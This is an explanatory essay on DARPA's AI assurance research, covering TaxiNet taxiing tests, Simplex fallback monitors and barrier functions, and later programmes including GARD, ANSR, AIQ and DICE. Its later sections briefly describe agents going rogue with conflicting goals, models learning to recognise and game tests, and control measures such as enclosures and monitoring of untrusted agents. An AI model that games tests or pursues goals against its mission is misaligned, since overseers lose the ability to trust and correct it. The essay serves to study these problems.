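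## The taxiing aircraft: testing a learned controller and a fallback

Boeing set the Assured Autonomy teams a taxiing problem. The company had built TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway's centreline using pictures from a camera on the right wing. TaxiNet's neural network turns each picture into two numbers: how far the aircraft is left or right of the line, and the angle between its nose and the line. A conventional, handwritten controller uses these numbers to steer.

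Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. This is easy to specify because it concerns the aircraft's position, so nobody has to define a centreline in terms of pixels. Proving that TaxiNet meets it is much harder, because the network has 24 layers and has to cope with any light and weather. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), a later attempt at verification, relied on a simplified model in which the aircraft moves in discrete steps. In the DARPA programme, researchers at Berkeley searched for conditions in which TaxiNet failed, while a team led by Collins Aerospace added monitors that could slow or stop the aircraft.

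### Searching for failures in a simulator

The Berkeley researchers used VerifAI, a toolkit for testing systems with learned components, which Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues introduced in *VERIFAI* (2019). The user describes the conditions of interest in a programming language called Scenic, for example a time of day that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 6 am and 6 pm. VerifAI then picks specific conditions, runs them in a simulator and scores the result. For TaxiNet, the simulator was X-Plane, which generated the camera images and modelled the aircraft's movement.

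The score measures the margin by which a run met or missed the specification. If the aircraft has to stay within 1.5 metres of the line and strays 4 metres from it, the score is −2.5. A search can use these scores to move towards conditions that nearly cause a failure, which would be impossible if each run gave only a pass or a fail.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Boeing did not tell the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so the team could not target known gaps. They varied the aircraft's starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day, and let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds in each run. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline and at up to 30 degrees to it, the team relaxed the requirement, giving the aircraft ten seconds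 to get within 1.5 metres of the line and requiring it to stay there afterwards.

In over 4,000 randomly chosen runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement only 55.2% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs. The researchers chose the mix of test conditions, and a start 8 metres off the line would be rare in normal use, so these rates do not estimate how often TaxiNet would fail at a real airport. But the researchers had made sure that the aircraft could always reach the line in time, so a failed run indicated a fault. When they repeated failed runs with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimate, the controller met the requirement every time, which showed that the errors came from the network.

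Plotting the scores against each condition showed that TaxiNet consistently failed in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway around 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted markings. Its poor performance between 2 and 3 pm in clear weather was harder to explain, since the pictures were bright and it had done very well at noon.

The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow appears in the image shortly after noon and that clouds make it much fainter. They repeated the clear-weather tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. Because nothing else had changed, this is convincing evidence that the shadows caused the fluctuations. Testing TaxiNet only at noon would have missed the problem, however many tests were run.

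### What retraining fixed

The researchers then trained new versions of the network on as many pictures as Boeing had used, but took them from the full range of conditions.

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
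| Retrained with more pictures of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud, but the crossing remained difficult. The version trained with extra pictures of the crossing rarely left the runway there but still tended to stray several metres from the line, and it did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers added pictures of the crossing to further train the version that had passed 82% of runs, and its pass rate fell to 73%. An engineer who corrects one weakness in a network therefore has to repeat the other tests.

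Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system. However, TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing never intended to deploy, and the team had completed only one cycle of testing and retraining. The results also depend on X-Plane's images resembling those from a real camera.

DARPA, Toyota and four NSF grants funded this work, so NSF was supporting research on the safety of learned components at least three years before it made its first grants under that name.

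### Simplex and its origins

If engineers cannot remove the last failures from a network, they can try to limit the damage with a fallback controller. The Collins team used a design called Simplex, which Lui Sha and others developed at the Software Engineering Institute, a Defense Department-sponsored research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex as a way for factories and the armed forces to upgrade control software without shutting anything down, a purpose unrelated to machine learning.

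Critical systems often run copies of the same program on several computers and follow the majority. Sha and colleagues pointed out that this makes upgrades awkward. A new version has no effect if engineers install it on only a minority of the copies, but if they install it on a majority, a bug in it brings down the whole system. Under Simplex, the old controller stays ready and takes over from the new one if the machine gets close to danger. The two controllers can behave quite differently as long as both can keep the machine safe.

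Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explained the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast one. They run the fast program first, allow it only to rearrange the items, and check whether the result is in order, which takes a single pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final output is always correct.

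Steering commands are harder to check than sorted lists, because it is often impossible to tell whether a command is right. Simplex therefore checks the state a command would lead to, and lets the command through if the trusted controller could still recover from that state. Sha's practical example was the Boeing 777, whose designers paired a sophisticated controller with a simpler one derived from the 747's. The aircraft should stay within the limits in which the simpler controller could take over.

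Sha wanted engineers to prove that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the trusted part, that the trusted part always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults they have allowed for. HACMS engineers had tackled corruption by using seL4 to separate the camera software from flight control.

DARPA's demonstration used Simplex, a method that civilian and military funders had already supported for years. In 2008 Sha acknowledged support from NSF, the Office of Naval Research, Rockwell Collins and others, and he named Darren Cofer, who later led the Collins work on taxiing, among his collaborators. A later funder that wanted a trusted fallback, as ARIA did for its AI safety programme, could have taken the idea from this older literature rather than from DARPA.

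### When the fallback has to act

Suppose that an aircraft is taxiing at speed *v* towards a stationary obstacle at distance *d*, and that the fallback is to brake. The brakes take effect a time *t* after the monitor raises the alarm and then slow the aircraft at a rate *a*. It covers a distance *vt* before the brakes take effect and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, so the distance to spare is

*h* = *d* − *vt* − *v*²/(2*a*).

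At 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, the aircraft covers 5 metres before it starts to slow and another 20 before it stops. The fallback must therefore act at least 25 metres from the obstacle. At half the speed, the stopping distance is only 7.5 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the aircraft moves a metre between checks at the higher speed, so the monitor should act at 26 metres, plus a margin so that the aircraft stops short of the obstacle.

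The function *h*, called a barrier function, is the braking car's certificate with an allowance added for reaction time. It is negative wherever the aircraft can no longer stop in time. A Simplex monitor lets the main controller run until *h* is nearly zero, then switches to the fallback.

Engineers can also use a barrier function as a filter, which limits the main controller gradually. A common rule limits how fast *h* may fall, per second, to a fixed multiple of its current value. If *u* is the aircraft's acceleration, *h* changes at the rate −*v* − *ut* − *uv*/*a*, which is −10 − 4.5*u* with the numbers above. With a multiple of one, the filter allows only values of *u* for which −10 − 4.5*u* ≥ −*h*. The table compares the two methods for an aircraft moving at 10 metres per second. For simplicity, the filter's figures are calculated as if the brakes acted immediately, with the 5-metre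 reaction allowance kept in reserve.

| Distance to obstacle | Distance to spare (*h*) | Simplex switch | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 15 m | No action | Accelerate at no more than 1.1 m/s² |
| 35 m | 10 m | No action | Do not accelerate |
| 30 m | 5 m | No action | Brake at 1.1 m/s² or more |
| 25 m | 0 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² | Brake at 2.2 m/s² or more |

If the main controller's command is within the limit, the filter passes it on. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest command within the limit. Hobbs and colleagues prefer filters for their smoothness, since a simple switch can flip rapidly between controllers and wear out the machinery, but filters generally need more computing power. However, the more recent *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) reports that barrier filters can also produce rapid switching,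 and recommends Simplex where computing power is scarce and a fast response is needed.

### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation guarantees a safe stop only if its inputs are right. With wrong inputs, the aircraft can hit the obstacle even when the monitor works as designed, as it does in the following two cases. If the distance sensor reads 5 metres too long, the fallback acts at 20 metres and the aircraft hits the obstacle at 5 metres per second. If the sensor is accurate but a wet runway halves the braking, the aircraft needs 45 metres to stop. When the fallback acts at 25 metres, the aircraft hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second.

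Engineers can allow for such errors by planning for the worst sensor reading and the wettest runway. But an aircraft that always brakes at 45 metres will often slow down or stop unnecessarily.

The guarantee also requires a fallback to be available at all times. Stopping usually works for a taxiing aircraft, but not if another aircraft is about to land behind it. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop, so its fallback might be to circle in clear airspace. Even a well-tested fallback may be unsuitable at times. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system, for instance, does not pull the aircraft up during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre.

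### The monitors on the taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) starts from the aviation software standard DO-178C, under which developers must show that a program meets its requirements and does nothing else. They trace the code to the requirements and check that their tests exercise all of the code. This doesn't work for a neural network, because no line of its code corresponds to a particular requirement. Cofer's team therefore treated the network as untrusted and relied on the system around it for assurance.

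Their monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network. The preferred monitor added up GPS velocity readings. A conventional vision program detected the painted line, corrected the GPS estimate and took over if GPS failed or became less accurate. If neither was available, a third monitor used inertial sensors, starting from the last good estimate. The team also checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data, which helped determine when the system could return to normal operation after slowing or stopping.

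Software selected the most reliable estimate and gave one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The slow command was meant to avoid needless stops on the runway, which cause problems of their own. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. The team used formal specifications to generate the software that selected monitors and issued commands, with proofs that it was correct.

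To test the system, the team deliberately trained two networks badly. They trained one on morning pictures and ran it at 4 pm, and trained the other on afternoon pictures and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. The faults were realistic, because the time of day had strongly affected TaxiNet in the Berkeley tests. But two examples cannot establish a failure rate, and both faults were in the network alone. A fault that also affected a monitor would be a harder test. For example, the missing paint at the runway crossing could mislead both the network and the vision monitor, leaving the system to rely on GPS.

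Cofer asked whether engineers can build monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the network. They could for taxiing, because GPS and a runway map give the aircraft's position fairly directly. But a conventional system could therefore have done much of the network's job. A network is most useful for tasks that no simpler program can do, such as telling whether a shape ahead is a person. It is much less clear what information an independent monitor would use in those cases.

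### DARPA's live test

Boeing and the research teams also tested their tools on a small aircraft. According to DARPA, the system detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered around it. When the testers obscured the camera or added noise to the images, the system stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

DARPA attributes these responses partly to an "eyes-closed" safety kernel from Berkeley. Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020), in *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, illustrate the method with a car that may lose sight of a cat. Once it does, the car has to allow for the cat being anywhere it could have reached since then. The researchers calculate in advance all the situations in which the car could still avoid all of those places. While the car stays within this set, it has a safe manoeuvre left even if it loses sight of the cat.

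The taxiing example shows how cautious this is. An aircraft at 10 metres per second takes 4.5 seconds to stop, including the reaction time. In that time, a truck moving at 5 metres per second could drive 22.5 metres towards it. An aircraft that loses sight of the truck must therefore begin to stop at 47.5 metres instead of 25.

DARPA describes the kernel as a way to detect unusual inputs and choose a safe response, but Laine and colleagues explicitly leave detection to other methods. Their guarantee applies only once a detector has flagged the camera as unreliable. If a lens mists over too gradually for any detector to react, the safe manoeuvre never starts. DARPA's account of the live test doesn't give the number of trials or the rates of missed detections and false alarms, so it shows that the responses can work but not how often they do.

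The demonstrations on land and under water raise the same difficulty. HRL's researchers used their tools to predict failures, confirmed them in simulation and then drove the Army's vehicle along a planned path around obstacles. The underwater vehicle did in one mission what would normally take several. DARPA reports that this saved time and energy, but gives no figures for safety.

### The price of false alarms

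A monitor that is right 99% of the time may still be unusable. If it runs ten checks a second and raises a false alarm on 1% of them, it will raise six false alarms per minute of taxiing on average. If the checks are independent, the chance of a minute without a false alarm is about 0.2%.

An engineer could require three alarms in a row before braking. If errors were independent, a false stop would then happen less than once in a thousand minutes. The aircraft would travel 2 metres further before it reacted, so the monitor would have to start raising the alarm at 28 metres instead of 26. But errors in camera pictures are rarely independent. Glare lasting several seconds can cause dozens of false alarms in a row, so requiring three would not prevent a false stop.

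Hobbs and colleagues report that the requirements for the F-16's ground-collision system were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which helps explain why preventing collisions came last. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to make the system wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted. False alarms matter much less for lift doors, because reopening for nobody does little harm and closing on a person could cause an injury.

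### Learned controllers in later flights

After taxiing, Collins and Boeing worked on avoiding other aircraft. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) describes a demonstration in which a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a route around an approaching aeroplane. Runtime assurance software predicted where both aircraft would go and chose between the plans. The team again tested it with a deliberately defective network, and with a moving patch of bad weather. Cofer still considered vision the hardest use of neural networks to verify. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing later took its work on taxiing to the European aviation regulator. The two organisations used a Cessna Caravan to help establish what rules safety-related AI should meet.

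The Air Force's laboratory also combined learning with runtime assurance. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), researchers including Hobbs used small drones to test neural networks they had trained to inspect spacecraft.

Fighter aircraft attracted more attention. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, an AI agent flew the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, against a human pilot. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes this as the first such dogfight with real aircraft. Fortune (2024) reported that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, later rode in the VISTA while AI flew it at more than 550 miles an hour.

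In July 2026 an AI agent flew an F-16 from the operational fleet at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. DARPA (2026) says engineers added the equipment without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can move between human and AI control with a switch. The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* adds that the team spent months on ground tests and checked the modified jets in flight in June before letting an agent take control. Pilots stay in the cockpit to monitor the agents. Small Wars Journal's *The F-16 Flies With AI* (2026) says six jets have been modified, and that a pilot commands the take-off and can override the AI at any time.

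These arrangements resemble Simplex, with a pilot as both the monitor and the fallback. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force mentions an automatic monitor in its account of the flights. A trained pilot can recognise dangers that nobody has written into a specification but takes time to react, and a jet flying at 550 miles an hour covers about 250 metres in a second. Brigadier General James Valpiani, then the programme's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI. DARPA plans to use the F-16s to prepare for teams of uncrewed aircraft under human command, which will have no pilot on board to take over.

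## XAI, GARD, ANSR and AIQ: DARPA's other approaches to trustworthy AI

Assured Autonomy was a small part of DARPA's work on AI. *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, a DARPA paper, puts the agency's AI investment since 2018 at more than $2 billion, in techniques ranging from statistical learning to symbolic reasoning. Trust also meant different things in different programmes. A general DARPA call for proposals defined trustworthy systems as ones that work competently, "interact appropriately with humans", and behave ethically, whereas keeping an aircraft within 1.5 metres of a centreline involves only competence.

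### XAI: helping people judge a machine's advice

The Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was for people who act on a machine's output. For example, an intelligence analyst whose software recommends investigating some activity needs to know when to rely on the software, and a proof that its code meets a specification would not help much with that.

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha split the problem into models that are easier to explain, interfaces that present the explanations, and the psychology of what makes an explanation effective. DARPA made psychology a separate technical area at its 2016 event for bidders. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led that work, reviewing psychological theories of explanation and developing ways to measure whether users had understood a system.

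The user studies had mixed results. Researchers at Oregon State University taught 124 people a strategy game and asked them to predict an AI player's next move 14 times. After each prediction, some participants saw which parts of the screen had most affected the AI's decision. Others saw the rewards the AI expected from each option, both kinds of explanation, or neither. Accuracy varied a lot with the situation in the game, but the researchers found no evidence that any group improved over time. They later suggested that people may struggle to form a coherent picture of an AI that has no coherent model of its task. They built an AI player with such a model and found the results encouraging.

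In a 2021 retrospective, the programme's managers concluded that people prefer to have explanations and benefit most from them when the system is wrong. They also found that the effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse, and that no technique suits every user. An explanation does not make a system safer by itself, and one that is persuasive but inaccurate may lead someone to trust a wrong answer.

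### GARD: resisting deliberate deception

DARPA announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception in 2019. Researchers had already shown that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, and many published defences had failed once attackers adapted to them. DARPA wanted a theory of which systems can be defended, defences against broad classes of attack, and a fair way to test those defences.

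A guarantee in this field usually means that no change to the input below a certain size can alter a classifier's answer. An engineer might prove, for example, that the answer stays the same if every pixel's brightness changes by up to 2%. The proof does not cover a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels a great deal. It also does not show that the original answer was right.

Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams working on defences. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research worked on shared evaluation tools, which DARPA publicised in 2021. The tools included a testbed called Armory, a software library that IBM had started before the programme, and a set of photographs for testing defences against printed patterns in real scenes. Most of this work came from machine learning and computer security. The tools are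 valuable because they let researchers compare defences under the same conditions, but they do not provide the guarantee in the programme's name.

DARPA was pessimistic about such guarantees by June 2022, when it published the call for its next assurance programme, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022). The agency wrote in the call that theorists had found some weaknesses of machine learning, including this one, to be "fundamental".

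### The verdict on Assured Autonomy

In the same document, DARPA described Assured Autonomy as a partial success. It credited the programme with verification tools, monitors, recovery strategies that avoid the worst accidents, and a framework for assurance cases. But it said high levels of autonomy "remain elusive", and blamed machine learning itself more than the methods for assuring it.

One complaint was that engineers could now find defects in a network faster but could fix them only by retraining, which might not remove the defect or help the network in new situations. The Berkeley researchers had run into the same problem when they retrained TaxiNet.

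DARPA's other complaint was about the fallback controller. It accepted that monitoring and recovery keep a vehicle safe, but argued that a vehicle that falls back too often cannot complete its mission. Suppose a surveillance drone's mission lasts an hour and its monitor has a 2% chance of sending it home each minute. The drone would have a 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%, chance of finishing. To finish 95% of its missions, it would have to turn back less than once in about 1,170 minutes of flight. A less sensitive monitor would let more missions finish but would also miss more real dangers, so DARPA wanted learned components that needed the fallback less often.

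### How ANSR combined networks with rules

Symbolic reasoning uses explicit statements, such as rules and equations, that a person can read and a computer can combine by logic. Engineers have long used it to run autonomous vehicles and can verify it with established tools. But it works badly on camera images and in any situation that the people who wrote the rules did not expect. DARPA gave the example of Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge whose tens of millions of rules were still inadequate for many real tasks.

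DARPA hypothesised that neural networks fail in unfamiliar conditions partly because they cannot use background knowledge. It sketched one possible remedy and left bidders free to propose others. In ordinary training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to fit the data better. In DARPA's sketch, these adjustments alternate with a search for a combination of equations or small programs that reproduces the same data. The system combines the network with these equations or programs, measures the fit again and repeats the process until the equations or programs stop changing. When the finished system receives a new input, it revises its answer until the answer is consistent with both parts.

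Suppose a drone's network reports a truck where the map shows the inside of a building. The symbolic part has a rule that trucks cannot drive through walls, so the system looks for another reading of the image, such as a truck in the street behind. An engineer can also inspect the rule, which they could not do if the same knowledge were spread over millions of numbers.

DARPA cited two recent results as grounds for confidence. In one, a system learned to control a vehicle through a small program that people could read and verify, and it avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. In the other, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's errors about where objects were, raising accuracy to 30–40% above the baseline in several cases. Both results were on specific problems, so they showed only that the approach was worth trying.

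The test problem was much harder. A drone had to survey a busy city district without human help and map friendly, hostile and neutral people and vehicles. It would also carry an "effects payload", a military term that covers weapons, with a human supervising its use. Three technical areas funded the hybrid algorithms, specification and assurance, and the drones and test missions, respectively. The fourth funded a red team to attack the assurance claims, as professional testers had done in HACMS.

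The assurance teams had to divide the system's possible behaviour into regions where they could prove it met its specification and regions where they could not. They then had to make the proved region cover as much of the expected mission as possible and estimate the risk in the rest. This was a more modest aim than proving the whole system safe, and it addressed the complaint about fallbacks, because a drone that stays in the proved region has less need of a fallback.

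### ANSR's targets and results

DARPA asked for a tenfold improvement over existing methods. It expected those methods to recognise about 60% of objects, so for that task the target must have meant cutting the error rate from about 40% to about 4%. It also wanted performance to fall by less than 5% when the red team changed a scene's contents, for example by altering how vehicles moved. The programme would begin in simulation and end with live exercises at military sites.

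In *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), DARPA quotes the programme's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, describing trust as confidence that a system can perform "an underspecified task". But a proof needs a precise specification, so the assurance teams could prove that the drone keeps its distance from buildings, but probably not that it has correctly judged who is hostile.

Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Names Teams to Undertake Artificial Intelligence Assurance Projects* reported that DARPA had selected four teams from companies and universities. The research institute SRI also took part. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, published by SRI, lists SRI's funding as $5.4 million, more than half the initial value of HRL's contract under Assured Autonomy.

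It is unclear how close the teams have come to the targets. DARPA planned three phases of 18, 15 and 15 months from January 2023, so the live exercises should take place between October 2025 and the end of 2026. Until their results are public, the main evidence for the hybrid approach comes from earlier, smaller experiments.

### Was scaling up unsustainable?

In the ANSR call, DARPA also dismissed the main trend in industrial research, which was to build models with hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It called this "not sustainable" because of the computing power and data required, and because of scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as models grow. DARPA (2022) repeated the point about computing and data when it announced the programme.

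The argument had some basis. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, an article by Thompson and colleagues that DARPA cited, estimated that the computing needed had grown with at least the ninth power of the improvement in performance. On that estimate, nobody could keep improving models this way for long, because halving a model's error rate takes at least 512 (2⁹) times as much computing, and halving it again takes at least 262,000 times the original amount.

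But the prediction was wrong about the following four years. Companies kept scaling up, and their models improved enormously. The ninth-power rule describes what extra computing power achieves with the methods of its time, but researchers kept finding methods that achieved more with the same amount. Companies were also willing to spend far more than DARPA's argument assumed.

DARPA's later documents record the change. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), a call for research on guarantees for generative AI, said that AI had come close to human performance in planning and writing text. In a 2026 call for research on groups of AI agents, DARPA wrote that scientific discovery with machine learning "continues to explode", partly because agents could write good code. *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda for universities, discussed how to check the output of scientific models that were beginning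 to surpass human experts.

DARPA made two other points in 2022 that do not depend on this prediction. The first was that military systems often have little data and computing power. That is still true of a drone that has lost its radio link, although it could carry a small model trained with the help of a large one. The second was that larger models would not be easier to assure, and the evidence supports this. The 2024 call says that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can and cannot do "do not currently exist", and cites evidence that larger models are more likely to leak their training data. A model can therefore become much more capable without anyone being able to state the conditions under which it is safe.

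### AIQ: guaranteeing what a language model can do

AI Quantified is DARPA's attempt to supply such a statement for generative models. Its manager, Patrick Shafto, objected to testing AI with quizzes designed for people. A person who answers a question correctly can usually answer it again when it is reworded, but DARPA (2024) reports that a chatbot may give a completely different answer if the order of the words changes. Shafto wanted guarantees about generalisation, so that engineers could use a model's results on some questions to predict its results on others.

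DARPA asked for predictions at three levels. At the lowest, a team measures a model on some problems and predicts its score on similar ones. At the next, the team predicts the model's performance on a class of problems, such as logical reasoning in medicine, from the skills those problems require. At the highest, the team predicts which model will do best on a class of problems, if possible from the model's design before anyone has trained it.

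The call lists several kinds of mathematics that might work. The simplest is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change. If *f*(*x*) is the model's score on question *x*, the condition is

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *y*).

Suppose the model scores 0.9 on one question and a reworded version lies at a distance of 0.1. If *L* is 0.5, the score on the new version is at least 0.85. If *L* is 20, the formula allows the score to fall by 2, which guarantees nothing because scores run from 0 to 1. The limits engineers can prove for large networks tend to be very loose. Distance between questions is also hard to define, because adding "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses the correct answer.

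For classes of problems, DARPA suggested inferring the hidden skills behind a model's answers or using topology, the mathematics of properties that shapes keep when stretched. It suggested comparing designs with optimal transport, which measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. DARPA was also open to other approaches.

Better measurement can settle some questions without a new theorem. In its call, DARPA criticises the idea that abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and attributes the effect to poor scoring. Suppose a test requires a ten-digit answer and gives no partial credit. If a model gets each digit right half the time, independently, it passes about 0.1% of the questions. At 90% per digit it passes 35%, and at 99% it passes 90%. The scores suggest a sudden leap, although the underlying skill may have improved steadily.

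AIQ aimed to predict scores to within 5% of their true value. That would be very useful for choosing between models, but it is a weak safety guarantee. A team could meet the target by predicting a perfect score for a model that succeeds 96% of the time, which means it fails once in every 25 attempts.

DARPA expected mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists or statisticians to lead the theoretical teams. It wanted computational, cognitive and behavioural scientists to test the theories on Llama and at least one other openly available model. In *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the software company Kitware describes its $3.7 million contract to build an evaluation framework and run tests. DARPA planned two 18-month phases starting in January 2025, so the second phase, on how to choose between model designs, should have begun in mid-2026.

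### Robots, rules and explanations without users

DARPA also paid for smaller studies of robots that run on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Its *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)* invited ideas from individual researchers, and MeriTalk reports that each could receive up to $300,000 for a year. The robots take instructions in ordinary language and work in places that nobody has prepared for them. DARPA contrasts them with existing autonomous systems, whose designers choose a narrow set of operating conditions. The robots are much harder to assure because engineers can't rely on such limits, as they can when they verify a taxiing aircraft and know that it will be on a runway.

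In 2026 DARPA returned to combining learning with logic in its CLARA programme. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, programme manager Grosof (2026) criticised companies for adding specialised reasoning tools to systems built around machine learning. He wanted logic inside the learned components, so that a computer could automatically prove each answer and show the proof to a user.

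Such proofs can require an impossible amount of computing. A full table of probabilities for 600 statements, each true or false, has 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, more than 10¹⁸⁰. But if the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, a computer needs only 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 entries. Grosof wants teams to use such structure so that computing time grows at a manageable rate. The smaller tables are accurate only if the groups are independent. In a supply network, they might not be, because one storm could delay deliveries in many groups at once.

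One of Grosof's examples is a targeting system with a built-in rule against attacking too close to a school bus. A proof can show that the system applied the rule correctly to the information it had. But if a neural network failed to recognise the bus, the system can prove that the attack was permitted and still hit the children. Grosof also requires the combined systems to make fewer wrong decisions than existing ones, which is a sensible check because the proofs alone would not reveal such errors.

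CLARA also shows how far DARPA has moved from XAI's view of explanation. A bidder asked whether logical proofs would be enough to show "strong explainability to humans" or whether teams should plan research on human subjects. DARPA replied in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) that it did not expect teams other than the independent evaluators to need approval for such research. Its metric instead allows each step of an explanation to unfold into at most ten parts. This seems optimistic given the results of the XAI studies.

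The awards are small. SamSearch's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026) gives a limit of $2 million per award, and DARPA (2026) planned for work to begin on 22 June.

### AI agents and the return of intent

Assured Autonomy had left intent out of its definition of safety, but intent matters for AI agents, which plan and use software tools over many steps. In *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), DARPA asked for groups of agents that can carry out long military missions without a central coordinator. It wanted the groups to withstand some members being lost, being captured or "going rogue" by developing goals that conflict with the mission.

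The targets grow from 500 agents in the first phase to 100,000 in the third. If each of 100,000 agents sent a message to every other, there would be about 10 billion messages, so DARPA wants the number of messages to grow only in proportion to the number of agents. One suggested method is an auction in which agents bid for the parts of a mission they can do. If an agent fails, the others bid for its task, and nobody has to replan the whole mission.

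DARPA suggested activation steering to keep each agent in its role. Researchers record a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it answers a question in its assigned role, then subtract the activations recorded without the role. The difference is a direction *v* that represents the role. While the agent works, a controller adds a multiple of *v* to the model's activations. The agent may drift from its role if the multiple is too small, or be unable to adapt if it is too large. The third-phase target is to prevent drift over 10,000 steps of reasoning while an adversary feeds the agent misleading information.

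DARPA invited control theorists, game theorists and formal-methods specialists to work on this. Like the barrier filter on a taxiing aircraft, the method corrects a controller gradually instead of replacing it. But the filter used a known equation for stopping distance, whereas *v* is estimated from a sample of answers, and nobody has shown that an agent that stays close to *v* will behave safely.

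DARPA also argued that larger models alone would not solve the problems of coordinating many agents. Its 2022 prediction failed, which is a reason for some caution about this claim. In the same call, it noted that better reasoning makes agents respond more to rewards and penalties, which may make them easier to control.

DARPA's AI Forge agenda covers intent in more detail and distinguishes two ways a model can end up with the wrong goal. Its designers may reward something other than what they want, or the model may learn a goal that fits the training examples but leads it to act wrongly in a new situation. DARPA also warns that capable agents can learn to recognise a test and "game" it.

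The agenda divides the work into interpretability, control and robustness against attack. Control means techniques for making AI reliably do what people intend, so it covers much more than control theory. For example, DARPA wants secure software enclosures for agents that may be untrustworthy, and ways to intervene while an agent is running, such as taking away one of its tools. Checking every action before it happens would be too slow, so one proposal is to require prior approval only for high-stakes actions and monitor the others afterwards. These ideas resemble runtime assurance, although danger is harder to define for an agent than for an aircraft.

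GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists AI assurance as a fourth area on the second round's agenda. The assurance topics include how to keep trust in a system justified as conditions change. The dynamic assurance cases that Neema requested in 2017 had the same aim.

### Which disciplines DARPA paid for

| Programme | Call | What the research was meant to establish | Main disciplines |
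|---|---|---|---|
| XAI | 2016 | That users understand a system and trust it appropriately | Machine learning, interface design, psychology |
| GARD | 2019 | That deliberate deception does not change a system's output | Machine learning, learning theory, computer security |
| ANSR | 2022 | That a hybrid system meets its specification over most of a mission | Machine learning, symbolic AI, formal verification, robotics |
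| AIQ | 2024 | That test results predict performance on other problems | Mathematics, statistics, theoretical computer science, cognitive science |
| CLARA | 2026 | That a proof supports each answer | Logic, machine learning |
| DICE | 2026 | That groups of agents keep to their mission | AI, control theory, formal methods, game theory |
| AI Forge | 2026 | That people can understand, control and secure advanced AI | Mostly machine learning and computer security |

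A civilian funder looking to DARPA for a model of AI safety research could have chosen psychology, pure mathematics or computer security. If it chose control theory and formal verification instead, DARPA's example can explain at most where it found the idea, not why it preferred that idea to the others.

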